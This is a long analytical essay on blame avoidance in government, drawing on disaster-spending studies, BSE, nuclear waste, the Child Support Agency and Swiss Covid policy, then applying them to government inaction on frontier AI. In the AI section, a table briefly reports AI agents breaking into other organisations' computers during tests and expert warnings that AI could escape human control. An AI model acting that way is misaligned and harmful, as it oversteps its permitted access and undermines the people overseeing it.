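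The table shows the change in the vote for the president's party, in percentage points, when spending rises from $1 to $10 per person. The figures follow from Healy and Malhotra's estimates.

| Type of spending | Change in vote (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| All relief | +0.8 (+0.3 to +1.2) |
| Relief paid directly to individuals | +0.9 (+0.5 to +1.3) |
| Other relief, such as debris removal | −0.1 (−0.6 to +0.4) |
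| Preparedness | −0.2 (−0.6 to +0.1) |

Relief spending won votes, at about $27,000 each, but the researchers detected no votes won by preparedness spending. They estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage over the next four-year election cycle, and about $15 in total after counting later cycles and allowing for interest and for flood defences wearing out. This larger estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly $3 to $27, but even the low end is well above the dollar spent.

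The government spent money largely as these incentives would suggest. From 1985 to 2004, it spent an average of about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief money went disproportionately to counties that had supported the president's party, but preparedness money did not. Presidents have little reason to direct preparedness money to their supporters if it earns no votes.

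Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for the voters' behaviour. Money from the final year before an election had about the same effect as money from all three years, so voters had not simply forgotten earlier spending. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president had paid for a project was probably not the main reason. Large projects fared no better with voters than small ones.

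The middle rows of the table show that voters rewarded relief only when it was paid to individuals. They gave no detectable reward for clearing debris, which also happens after a disaster. The best-supported explanation is that voters may be responding to the form of the spending, a payment or a public service, rather than to its timing. The data cannot settle this, because less than half a percent of preparedness money went to individuals.

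### What this implies for acting on a warning

These results support the worked example's assumption that acting early earns no credit. They also indicate that a governor who waits can recover some of the lost support by sending cheques after the dam fails, which the example left out. If relief payments cancel 12 units of blame (again an invented number) after any failure, whether or not the governor had lowered the water, then acting is in the governor's interest only when the chance of failure is above about 29 percent, up from 25.

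Healy and Malhotra found that voters gave no credit for prevention, but did not measure how much they blame officials who impose its burdens. The counties in the study received preparedness money, mostly at other taxpayers' expense, and voters there did not significantly turn against the president's party. A governor who lowers a reservoir, by contrast, takes water from farmers who know exactly what they have lost. Limits on an AI company would be closer to lowering the reservoir than to giving a county a grant for flood control.

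Disasters can briefly change what voters want. Experts had called California's levees a time bomb months before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, and after the storm the state's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put levees and flood pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differ, so these figures exaggerate the decline, but support for preparedness seems to have faded quickly.

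Disaster relief does not always win votes. After Katrina, the federal government sent more than $94 billion to the Gulf Coast, but the president's party still did badly in the next two national elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered the chaotic first days better than the money that followed.

### Do voters really not care about prevention?

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) challenged the conclusion that voters undervalue prevention. They argued that election results show what voters reward, but that people can't reward spending they have never heard of.

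Two surveys covered 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 more in 2023. In the first, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Even most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government preferred prevention. The preference held when people read arguments for relief, and again in 2023, when Covid was less on people's minds.

Participants also judged imaginary governors running for re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, while others had refused. Raising spending on prevention helped a governor about 3.3 times as much as raising it on relief. It increased the share of participants who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

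To check these answers against real votes, Gilens and colleagues found eleven general-election referendums on disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of legislature-referred general-election referendums on all subjects over a similar period. Eleven is too few to show that prevention is especially popular, and legislators may have waited until after a disaster to propose these measures. But the results are evidence against the idea that people support prevention only in surveys.

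Healy and Malhotra found that preparedness brought presidents no votes, and Gilens and colleagues found that people would reward it if they knew about it. Both findings can be right if voters did not know about it. A result from Healy and Malhotra's study fits this reading. In the late 1990s the federal government ran Project Impact, a well-publicised programme that gave 57 communities grants to prepare for disasters. The change in the vote between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable to the president's party in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways.

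Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. State legislators think the public cares more about relief than preparedness, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022). Legislators who believe this will put less effort into prevention and publicise it less, so voters will have little to reward and legislators will see no reason to change their minds.

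Gilens and colleagues told participants that prevention would mean higher taxes and cuts elsewhere, which makes the support more impressive. But they did not describe a particular group that would lose its livelihood, or let that group campaign against the governor, as farmers facing the loss of their irrigation water would.

### Comparing the records with the experiments

The survey evidence and the records of real episodes partly agree about accepting blame. Survey participants preferred leaders who took responsibility, and in England blame rose after the plainest denials. McLeish's career shows that a minister can survive an admission. But Morris's resignation had no measurable effect on the next day's coverage, so a full admission does not reliably quieten the press.

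The evidence on delegation is more mixed. In the vignette experiments, delegation lowered blame of politicians by a few points. It did not protect Morris, but the share of blame placed on EU governments nearly halved once the central bank took the lead. In the German experiment on bank bailouts, EU supervision did not protect governing parties.

These studies may reach different results partly because they measure different things. Newspapers mostly print what politicians, economists and columnists say, and these people know which institution bought the bonds. A voter deciding between parties may know only that taxpayers have paid for another bank.

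Blame also seems to depend on who made the decision. In the Zurich laboratory game, people punished whoever made the final choice. The central bank visibly made its own decisions, so it attracted the blame. In the English exam affair, the sacked chairman accused ministers of interfering in the regulator's work. Delegation should protect politicians less when the public suspects they were still giving orders.

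The surveys and the county voting records disagree most about prevention, which voters were enthusiastic about in the surveys but indifferent to in the county records. Experimenters tell every respondent what the governor did, while real voters often don't know. The surveys are therefore a better guide to how voters will react when a government publicises its precautions, and the election results are a better guide when it acts quietly.

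### What press counts miss

Press studies start with a controversy, so they cannot measure how well officeholders prevent one. This can make concealment look riskier for officeholders than it is. Suppose 100 governors hide a warning about a dam. Reporters expose five of them, and all five resign. Another 100 governors publish the warning. Forty of them face a controversy, and ten of those resign. A study of only the controversies would find that 100% of the governors who hid the warning resigned, compared with 25% of those who published it. Among all the governors, the rates are 5% and 10%.

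Only 5 percent of all the governors who hid a warning resigned, half the rate among those who published one. To a researcher working from newspapers, however, hiding a warning would look disastrous, because every governor caught doing it lost office, compared with only a quarter of those who published a warning and faced a row.

The same problem affects counts of obscured blame. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues could detect it only because newspapers still printed 59 accusations. If the arrangement with Libya had hidden the matter completely, they would have had nothing to classify. A low count can also mean that the underlying problem has shrunk or that editors have moved on.

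Healy and Malhotra largely avoided this problem by starting from data on spending and damage in nearly every county, whether or not reporters covered it. But their records include only what the government paid for, so they can't distinguish a flood wall that officials considered and dropped from one that nobody ever proposed.

A better record would begin with the warnings. Researchers could take every inspection report from a twenty-year period that rated a dam unsafe and follow what officials did next, including in the many cases that never made the news. They would still miss the inspections that officials chose not to order.

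## Case studies of delay and reassurance before harm was certain

After some disasters, investigators can read the letters and minutes that officials wrote before anyone knew the outcome. A case study based on those papers can start with the first warning rather than the first news report. The British government's handling of BSE, or "mad cow disease", left one of the fullest records of this kind.

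### BSE in Britain

BSE (bovine spongiform encephalopathy) destroys the brains of cattle. Government vets identified it in late 1986, and a year later they suspected that cattle were catching it from feed made with the remains of other animals. For almost ten years nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef.

| Date | What officials knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1986 to mid-1987 | Cattle had a new and fatal brain disease | Restricted what government vets could publish about it |
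| February 1988 | Some civil servants feared a risk to people | Sought outside advice and did not tell the public |
| Summer 1988 | An expert panel wanted sick cattle destroyed | Ordered their slaughter and banned the suspect feed |
| February 1989 | The panel thought the risk to people remote, but very serious if it was wrong | Published the report and relied on it for reassurance |
| November 1989 | Brain and spinal cord were the likeliest tissues to carry infection | Banned them from human food |
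| May 1990 | A pet cat had died of a similar disease | Told the public that beef was safe |
| Late 1995 | Some slaughterhouses were leaving spinal cord on carcasses | Tightened the rules and kept reassuring the public |
| 20 March 1996 | Ten young people had a new form of the brain disease CJD | Announced that BSE was the likeliest cause |

The Labour minister Nick Brown told the House of Commons that ministers had heard about the civil servants' fears by 24 February 1988 (Hansard, 2001). The agriculture minister in 1988, John MacGregor, had a proposal to slaughter sick cattle and compensate their owners. He wanted expert advice first, and the government appointed a panel under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood. Until August, farmers could still sell sick animals for food.

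At its first meeting, in June, the panel recommended the costly measure that ministers had put off, and the government adopted it within weeks. Asking the experts took about four months, but it also ended the hesitation, so the panel was not simply the buck-passing or delay it first appears to be.

Scientists were genuinely unsure whether BSE could harm people. Sheep have had a similar disease, scrapie, for more than two centuries without any known harm to people. Southwood's panel thought BSE had probably come from scrapie, so it had a reason to call the risk remote. Its report also warned that the consequences would be serious if that judgement was wrong.

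Ministers and officials repeated the panel's reassurance far more often than its warning, and for years they treated its report as if it had settled the matter. In May 1990, days after the news about the cat, the agriculture minister John Gummer offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. The cat's death suggested that BSE could spread to another species through food, which scrapie apparently had not done. This weakened the main argument for calling the risk remote, though it did not prove that people could catch the disease.

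The government acted more cautiously than it spoke. The 1989 ban on brain, spinal cord and certain other organs made sense only if BSE might harm people, and it probably prevented many infections. But the government's reassurances weakened the ban. Slaughterhouse workers and inspectors had heard them too, and many treated the ban as a formality. Brown told the Commons that the official inquiry had found significant failures of enforcement, which a political wish for a "culture of deregulation" had made worse.

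In Britain, 178 people have died of the new form of CJD. The European Union banned exports of British beef within a week of the 1996 announcement, farmers destroyed millions of cattle, and the crisis cost the Treasury billions of pounds. No minister resigned over it. The Conservatives lost the 1997 election heavily, but they had been far behind in the polls since 1992.

### A milder verdict than the popular story

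The BSE Inquiry (2000), chaired by the judge Lord Phillips, examined the government's conduct up to the day it announced that BSE had probably spread to humans. Many people remember BSE as a cover-up, but the inquiry found that the government "did not lie to the public", according to The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers*, whose headline is much harsher than the findings it reports. Ministers believed that the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing alarm. They kept telling people that beef was safe without explaining that BSE might spread to humans, and the inquiry called this campaign a mistake.

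The inquiry also rejected the charge that the agriculture ministry had favoured farmers over consumers, and thought most of the people who dealt with BSE deserved credit.

This makes BSE weaker evidence of blame avoidance than people commonly assume. A minister who believed the risk was tiny and expected a panic to ruin farmers needlessly could have made the same statements without considering his own career. The silence of early 1988 is harder to explain this way, because the government was asking experts about a danger it had not mentioned to the people eating the beef. Even then, ministers may have wanted to know more before they frightened anyone. The clearest lesson from the documents is that a government can mislead people while believing its own reassurances, if it describes an unresolved question as settled.

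The new Labour government announced the BSE inquiry in December 1997, so the ministers who ordered it were investigating their opponents. According to the London Review of Books' *The BSE Inquiry*, it cost £27 million, produced a 16-volume report and took more than twice the one year originally planned. The report treated the Conservatives more gently than many newspapers did, so it would have disappointed Labour if the party had hoped mainly to embarrass them.

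### Nuclear waste in the United States

British ministers handling BSE were waiting partly for scientific evidence. American politicians have spent over forty years putting off establishing a permanent disposal site for nuclear waste, although most experts have long agreed that the waste should be buried deep underground.

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Everyone who uses nuclear electricity would gain a little from a permanent burial site, but the people living near it would bear most of the risk and stigma. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 set up a long procedure for choosing a site. The energy department would study sites, the president would recommend one, the state concerned could veto it, and Congress could override the veto. The government also promised, in contracts with power companies, to start collecting their waste by 31 January 1998.

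Weaver used this search as an example in 1986 and predicted that the government was unlikely to name a site before 1990 or open one before 1998. Congress chose a site sooner than he predicted, telling the department in December 1987 to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. But no permanent site for this waste has opened anywhere in the country.

The order of events shows several strategies for avoiding blame. In May 1986 the department shortlisted sites in Nevada, Texas and Washington state, and shelved its search for a second site in the East and Midwest, saying the country would produce less waste than expected. Critics pointed instead to that November's midterm elections, because the search had alarmed voters in several eastern states.

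Then, in 1987, Congress acted quickly. The Speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington state, while Nevada had two representatives and two senators. Choosing Nevada removed every other candidate state from consideration at once. Legislators from outside Nevada who feared blame had good reason to vote for it, because the whole loss fell on people who could not vote against them.

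Nevada became harder to overrule as its politicians gained influence. President George W. Bush recommended Yucca Mountain in 2002, Nevada vetoed it, and Congress overrode the veto. The Department of Energy applied for a construction licence in 2008. By then Nevada was closely contested in presidential elections, and its senator Harry Reid led the Senate majority. Barack Obama opposed the site during his campaign, and in 2010 his administration moved to withdraw the application. It also appointed a commission on nuclear waste, which reported two years later and had no mandate to judge Yucca Mountain or propose another site. President Trump at first asked Congress for money to restart the licensing, then dropped the request in February 2020, an election year.

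The politics around the mountain changed between 2002 and 2010, while its geology stayed almost the same. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the department had ended the project for policy reasons, not technical or safety ones. That finding doesn't establish blame avoidance, because an official could sincerely believe that forcing a site on an unwilling state was wrong, or that decades of lawsuits would make the project unworkable. The 2012 commission recommended seeking local consent for much the same reasons.

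Waiting has also been safer than it sounds, because power companies keep old fuel in pools and then in steel and concrete casks, which can hold it for decades. The government can therefore still choose a better site. The main cost of the delay so far has been financial. The department spent about $15 billion on its search before 2010. Power companies sued because the government broke its promise to collect the waste, and taxpayers have paid them more than $10 billion in damages, with tens of billions more to come.

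That is roughly $30 per American so far, and few know they paid it. The money comes from a permanent fund for judgments against the government, so Congress never has to vote on it. A politician who reopened the search would face furious residents within weeks, while leaving it closed adds a few dollars a year to each American's share, for which no one is billed directly.

Delay in disposing of nuclear waste was not inevitable. In 1999 the US government opened a deep burial site in New Mexico for waste from nuclear weapons production, with considerable support from the nearby town of Carlsbad. Finland's parliament approved a site for spent fuel in 2001, after the local municipality agreed to take the fuel.

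### The Child Support Agency

The harm from BSE was uncertain and the harm from stored nuclear waste lies mostly in the future, but in the case of Britain's Child Support Agency, families were already going without money and the government knew it. In *Blame Games in the UK*, Hinterleitner (2020) asks how ministers could leave the problem largely unsolved for more than ten years without political damage.

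A Conservative government created the agency in 1993 to work out how much absent parents owed their children, collect the money and pass it on. The system was badly designed. Its formula was far too complicated, and lone parents on benefits had no reason to cooperate, since any maintenance they received came off their benefits in full. The agency also had to take over cases that the courts had already settled. Errors and unanswered cases piled up.

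Labour promised radical reform before the 1997 election and then proposed a simpler formula, with better incentives for lone parents. These changes depended on a new computer system, which the government did not expect before 2001. A long series of postponements followed.

- **November 2004.** After several delays, the government admitted that the computer system did not work. The agency's chief executive resigned. Ministers blamed the computer company and the system they had inherited from the Conservatives.
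- **September 2005.** Critics warned that the agency was about to collapse. The government apologised and promised another thorough reform.
- **November 2005.** The prime minister, Tony Blair, conceded that the agency was not suited to its job, but wanted to wait for proposals from its new chief executive.
- **January 2006.** Those proposals proved too expensive, and the minister for work and pensions announced another review.
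- **Summer 2006.** The review and a highly critical report by the government's auditors both appeared, and the minister announced that the agency would go.
- **November 2008.** A new body replaced it, eleven years after Labour had come to power.

By 2006 absent parents owed more than £3 billion in maintenance. Some managers lost their jobs over the agency, but no minister did. But blaming the Conservatives became less convincing. In November 2005 a writer in the *Guardian* proposed an official cut-off date after which governments could no longer blame their predecessors.

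Ministers agreed that the problem was serious and announced ever more reviews, which gave them something to say to angry constituents. In the staged retreat that Hood and colleagues describe, officials start by denying the problem if they can, but these ministers never did. Each new appointment gave them more time, because the newcomer could ask for a few months to study the matter. Four politicians held the work and pensions post between September 2004 and November 2005. (Hinterleitner places all four in 2005, but the first resigned in September 2004.) A new chief executive at the agency brought a similar pause.

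### Which controversies a government can ignore

Hinterleitner explains such cases by the public's interest in a controversy and the institutions around it. He calls a controversy salient if it is severe or new, or if it offends values people hold dear, and proximate if it affects most people's own lives. A health scandal that might harm anyone is both salient and proximate, and he doubts that any minister could make it look remote.

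The Child Support Agency was a salient issue but distant from most people's lives. Newspapers ran shocking stories about children in poverty. Left-wing readers saw a government failing poor mothers, and conservative readers saw fathers getting away without paying. Yet only a small part of the public had ever dealt with the agency, so most people had little idea how hard the system was to run or whether the latest reform was any good. Hinterleitner expects governments in this position to take symbolic action and blame others, as Labour did.

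In his view, distance alone would not have protected ministers for so long. British convention expects ministers to resign for personal wrongdoing, but not for every failure in their department. The agency also ran its own operations, so opposition politicians and newspapers mostly attacked its managers. Among the opposition parties, the Liberal Democrats called for the agency's abolition early on, but the Conservatives, who had created it, joined that demand only late. Because the opposition had no agreed alternative, the government could present each new reform as a reasonable next step.

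The same study covers another British case, the 2007 bankruptcy of Metronet, a private company that was renovating much of the London Underground. The Underground mattered to millions of passengers, but a failed contract did not offend their values as hungry children did. The government kept its policy of using private companies for public services. Since ministers escaped blame in both cases, British institutions probably explain more of the outcome than the type of controversy does.

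The resignation rule is less reliable than this account implies. Estelle Morris resigned after the exam grading affair, although nobody showed that she had been dishonest. In the Child Support Agency case, nearly every protective condition was present, so nobody can tell which ones ministers needed.

Hinterleitner argues that the government had a choice, because experts had called for a complete redesign as early as 1999. He acknowledges that the problem was very hard to fix, and that success would have earned little credit from a politically weak group. It is hard to tell whether this difficulty or fear of blame held the government back. An earlier government had damaged the system by launching a grand reform too fast, and a cautious minister might have wanted to avoid repeating that. The repeated reviews look more like blame avoidance, because a government that needs information seldom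 has to keep commissioning the same kind of study.

### Covid-19 in Switzerland

The Child Support Agency was under one government, whereas Swiss pandemic restrictions depended on a federal government and 26 cantons, each with its own elected leaders and public health powers.

In March 2020 the Swiss federal government declared an "extraordinary situation", which allowed it to decide for the whole country, and closed schools, shops and restaurants. On 19 June it returned the main responsibility to the cantons. Infections were low, and the emergency powers under the epidemics law were meant to be temporary. From October the government allowed events with more than 1,000 people again if a canton approved them.

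Cases then rose quickly, and by late October Switzerland had one of the highest infection rates in Europe. Geneva and other hard-hit western cantons closed their restaurants at the start of November, but many German-speaking cantons kept theirs open. The federal government tightened some national rules but left most closures to the cantons, and urged them to do more. Some cantonal leaders replied that the federal government should decide for everyone. The federal government finally closed restaurants across the country on 22 December. Roughly 7,000 people died of Covid-19 in Switzerland between October and the end of January, about four times as many as in the first wave.

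Hinterleitner, Honegger and Sager examined this episode in *Blame avoidance in hard times* (2023) and saw blame avoidance in how the two levels divided responsibility for the crisis. The sequence of events partly supports this interpretation. In March, when the public was frightened and restrictions were popular, both levels accepted federal control. By autumn restrictions had become divisive, and each level preferred that the other impose them.

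Officials also had other reasons to hesitate. Infection rates differed greatly between cantons in October, so local rules made sense at first. Cantons that closed businesses had to help compensate them, and a canton could save money by waiting for a federal order. Federal ministers were also reluctant to use emergency powers against cantons that had their own constitutional authority. Blame avoidance is most convincing as an explanation for the delay in December, when infections were high nearly everywhere and the argument for letting each canton decide had become weak.

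Swiss federal ministers share responsibility for the government's decisions and very rarely resign individually over policy failures. If they still passed decisions on to others, they were probably protecting something other than their jobs, such as their party's reputation or public trust in the government.

### What such cases can establish

The order of events can rule out some explanations. The second Covid-19 wave was well under way before the exchange between the Swiss federal government and the cantons peaked, so nobody could say in December that the danger was still hypothetical. In Nevada, the decision changed after the politics did, while the technical evidence stayed much the same. A count of delayed decisions would include both cases but miss these details.

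Documents can also show what officials wanted, but civil servants choose their words knowing that a minister or a future inquiry may read them, and few people write down that they are trying to escape blame. The BSE papers were good evidence against deliberate lying because they recorded what officials believed at the time, but they are much weaker evidence that nobody was worried about their career.

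Case studies share the main weakness of press counts, because both start from controversies that broke out. Parliament would not have spent £27 million investigating BSE if the disease had turned out to be harmless. Governments must often have called a risk remote and been right, but nobody has gone through the files from those cases to see whether ministers behaved any differently from those who dealt with BSE.

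Studying only delayed responses would hide the failures that come from acting. In February 1976 an American soldier died at Fort Dix, New Jersey, of a flu virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, who ran the government's disease control centre, recommended vaccinating the whole country. He argued in a memorandum that the administration could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. President Ford announced the programme in March.

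About 45 million people were vaccinated that autumn, but the pandemic never came. Some recipients developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, and the government halted the programme in December. The new administration dismissed Sencer a few weeks after taking office. In his memorandum, Sencer had treated needless deaths as both the greater harm and the greater political danger. Concern about blame may therefore have helped produce one of the fastest responses to a health warning in American history.

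## How to tell blame avoidance from other reasons for not acting on AI

Governments have heard warnings about frontier AI since 2023. A government that has done little in that time may be avoiding blame, but it may also doubt the warnings, dislike regulation or lack the power to act, and these reasons can look the same from outside. There is also no date by which the warnings can be judged wrong, whereas by the spring of 1977 it was clear that the swine flu pandemic had not come. Nobody has shown that frontier AI will cause a catastrophe, but the evidence that it can do serious damage has grown.

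### The warnings so far

| Date | Risk signal |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Thousands of people, including leading AI researchers, signed an open letter asking companies to pause work on more powerful models for six months |
| May 2023 | Hundreds of scientists and company heads signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
| January 2025 | An international group of 96 experts reported growing but inconclusive evidence that AI could help with hacking and biological attacks, or escape human control |
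| April 2025 | OpenAI said its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats |
| May 2025 | Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction |
| Spring 2026 | Two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, completed a simulated cyber-attack set by Britain's AI Security Institute |
| July to September 2026 | Companies disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers during tests |
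| September 2026 | OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra a "Critical" cyber risk, the first of its models to reach that level |
| December 2026 | The AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network |

In 2023 governments' evidence about the dangers of frontier AI was mostly the opinions of experts, some of whom ran AI companies. By 2025 they also had the companies' own test results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the state's governor, collected several of these. AI companies have mixed motives for publishing such results. A warning that a model is dangerous may impress customers, because a dangerous model is also a powerful one, but it invites regulation. According to Mathrubhumi, OpenAI delayed public access to GPT-6 Astra after rating it "Critical".

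Some of the most striking results of 2026 came from government testers, whom ministers cannot easily accuse of advertising. The UK AI Security Institute's spring results covered models from two companies, which suggested to the institute that the advance was not specific to one of them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at the institute's hardest cyber test, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The speed of progress surprised the institute, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not show how the models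 perform with safeguards on.

### Is there blame to avoid?

In polls, large majorities of Americans say they want AI safety rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey, described in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80 percent wanted the government to maintain such rules even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent put speed first. A year later, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In early 2026, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*.

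British opinion is similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72 percent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023.

Weaver expected officeholders to join the popular side when constituents are this one-sided, so if fear of voters were their only motive, we would expect them to pass more AI rules, or at least promise more. The pressure is probably weaker than the percentages suggest, because few people choose candidates based on AI. In a survey reported by Gizmodo, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, though its importance had risen more in a year than any other issue's.

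Like the surveys on disaster prevention, these polls leave out those who would lose from the policy. Respondents aren't told that a company might move its jobs to another state, and they answer without seeing the advertisements it might run against the policy.

Voters also don't agree on which politicians should act. In December 2025, Fox News pollsters found wide support for caution but little agreement about who should regulate AI (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). By May 2026, 54 percent of voters thought the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulation, 51 percent thought the federal government should, and 39 percent thought the states should (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

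Even voters who blame the government may see no better alternative. In September 2026, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 31 percent approved of how President Trump was dealing with it, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). But 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job, a larger share than trusted either one. In a CBS News poll, two-thirds of Americans also thought government policy would not make sure AI is used appropriately.

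After the break-ins, YouGov asked the British public who was most responsible for such incidents.

| Most responsible | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| The company that built and deployed the AI | 56% |
| Individual researchers or engineers | 14% |
| Government or regulators | 8% |
| The company whose systems the AI entered | 7% |
| Don't know | 14% |

In the worked example, a governor who expected a third or less of the blame never gained by acting. The 8 percent here is the share of people who blamed the government most, not the government's share of the blame. Someone who mainly blames an AI company can still vote against the minister who let it carry on. In the same poll, 61 percent wanted stricter government regulation of AI testing, and they may be less forgiving if a failure to regulate leads to a later incident. People would probably also answer differently after an attack that killed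 someone.

The AI itself could take some of the blame. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that people tend to blame a visible AI system for harm, which can shield the engineers, executives and institutions behind it. YouGov's figures can't be used to test this, since the five answers add up to 99 percent.

For now, an officeholder probably risks little blame from voters for either waiting or supporting moderate rules. Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg center thinks either party could even gain if it persuaded the public that it had the right approach. Companies and investors are more likely than voters to punish a politician for acting. But a disaster could quickly make waiting much riskier politically.

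### What governing parties say about AI

Politicians' speeches give some idea of how they want the public to see the issue. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find 5,317 speeches that dealt with AI and work, and to record whether each speaker presented AI as a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted done. In a sample that a researcher also coded by hand, the model's classification of speeches as relevant or not matched the researcher's 97.8 percent of the time.

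Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2 percent involved promoting or investing in AI and 21.8 percent involved regulating or restricting it. Governing parties stressed AI's opportunities more than opposition parties did, and its threats less, even with controls for country, year and type of party.

Blame avoidance would produce this pattern, because a minister who calls AI a threat to jobs will have to explain what the government is doing about it. But ministers are also responsible for economic growth and may want credit for attracting investment. A speaker's ideology also mattered more than whether they were in government. Among speeches that took a clear view, roughly nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat, while 80 to 86 percent of those from conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity.

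A better test would follow the same party as it moved between opposition and government. Labour took office in Britain in July 2024, in the middle of the period. If its speakers switched within months from describing AI as a threat to describing it as an opportunity, belief alone would be a poor explanation, although they could have been seeking credit as much as avoiding blame.

The study also covers jobs, a familiar political subject, and provides little evidence of how ministers discuss catastrophes. Speeches on AI and work made up about a third of 1 percent of the total, so most politicians have rarely had to take a position.

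### Six other reasons for holding back

At least six reasons unrelated to blame could explain why an officeholder does nothing about a sign of risk, and each should leave different evidence.

| Explanation | If it is the real reason, the officeholder | If the officeholder is avoiding blame, he or she |
|---|---|---|
| Real uncertainty | Orders tests and acts on clear results | Avoids ordering tests, or dismisses in public a risk that private advisers take seriously |
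| Belief in light regulation | Defends inaction openly, even when it is unpopular | Says little, and switches when opinion does |
| Competition with China | Opposes rules that slow companies down, but accepts others | Uses China as an excuse when a decision is awkward and drops it when voters want action |
| Lobbying | Gives way on details that companies care about and voters never notice | Gives way mainly on what voters would notice |
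| Lack of expertise | Hires experts and gives them money and powers | Sets up a body that takes questions from the press but has no powers |
| Disputes over jurisdiction | Claims the power, or asks for a law or court ruling to settle the matter | Says that the decision belongs to someone else |

**Uncertainty.** Bommasani and colleagues note that experts reading the same evidence in 2025 disagreed widely, with some thinking the gravest risks were decades away and others that they could arrive within months. A politician could sincerely agree with the first group. The list of signals helps here because the evidence changed over time. Someone who dismissed AI hacking in 2024 because it had never happened should have reconsidered after the break-ins of 2026, but could still reasonably doubt that AI will cause human extinction. Private advice is better evidence than public conduct, but it usually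 comes out late, as the BSE papers did.

**Light regulation.** In the Fox News poll of May 2026, 80 percent of voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, and 19 percent disagreed. A politician who openly argues for the minority view is probably not trying to avoid blame from voters in general. A politician who believes in light regulation would also tend to oppose new rules in other industries, and would have done so before AI became an issue.

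**China.** Some officials may oppose AI rules because they fear falling behind China, and the public shares this concern to some extent. In the Gallup survey, 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, yet most preferred safety rules to speed. Requiring companies to protect their models from theft should appeal to anyone worried about China, since Chinese spies are among the most likely thieves. An official who cites China against such a rule probably has another reason, but it could be a dislike of regulation or a donor's wishes rather than blame avoidance.

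**Lobbying** is the hardest explanation to separate from blame avoidance, because companies can threaten a politician with blame. If a company promises to spend millions on advertisements calling a legislator a job-killer, she may give way both because of lobbying and because she fears blame. The two are easier to tell apart in the text of a bill. Few voters will read how it defines a covered model or who may sue under it, so changes to those provisions point to lobbying.

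**Expertise.** Governments often know less about AI than the companies do, so an advisory institute is a sensible first step. Delegation looks more like blame avoidance if the government refuses to give the institute powers it has asked for while telling critics that the institute is dealing with the problem. As in the worked example, an agency that can only advise lets the government wait with less risk of blame.

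**Jurisdiction.** Officials who say they lack the legal power to act may be right. In 2024 the Supreme Court limited US agencies' freedom to apply broad laws to new circumstances, and one advocate of AI regulation told Time that this made it harder for Congress to leave AI to the agencies. In an ordinary dispute over jurisdiction, both authorities claim the power to decide. Buck-passing is more likely when both deny having it, as some Swiss cantons and the federal government came close to doing over restaurant closures.

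Election timing is relevant to every row of the table. Neither a technical dispute nor a sincere belief would explain why a report was published the week after an election. But legislatures also have fixed calendars and finish many bills at the end of a session, so a researcher should compare election years with other years before giving a date much weight. Several tests that agree would be much stronger evidence than one.

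### Can a demand for evidence be a way to delay?

An official who says "we need more evidence" may be uncertain or may be avoiding blame. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that people who set the standard of proof for AI rules too high will make it harder to gather the evidence they want.

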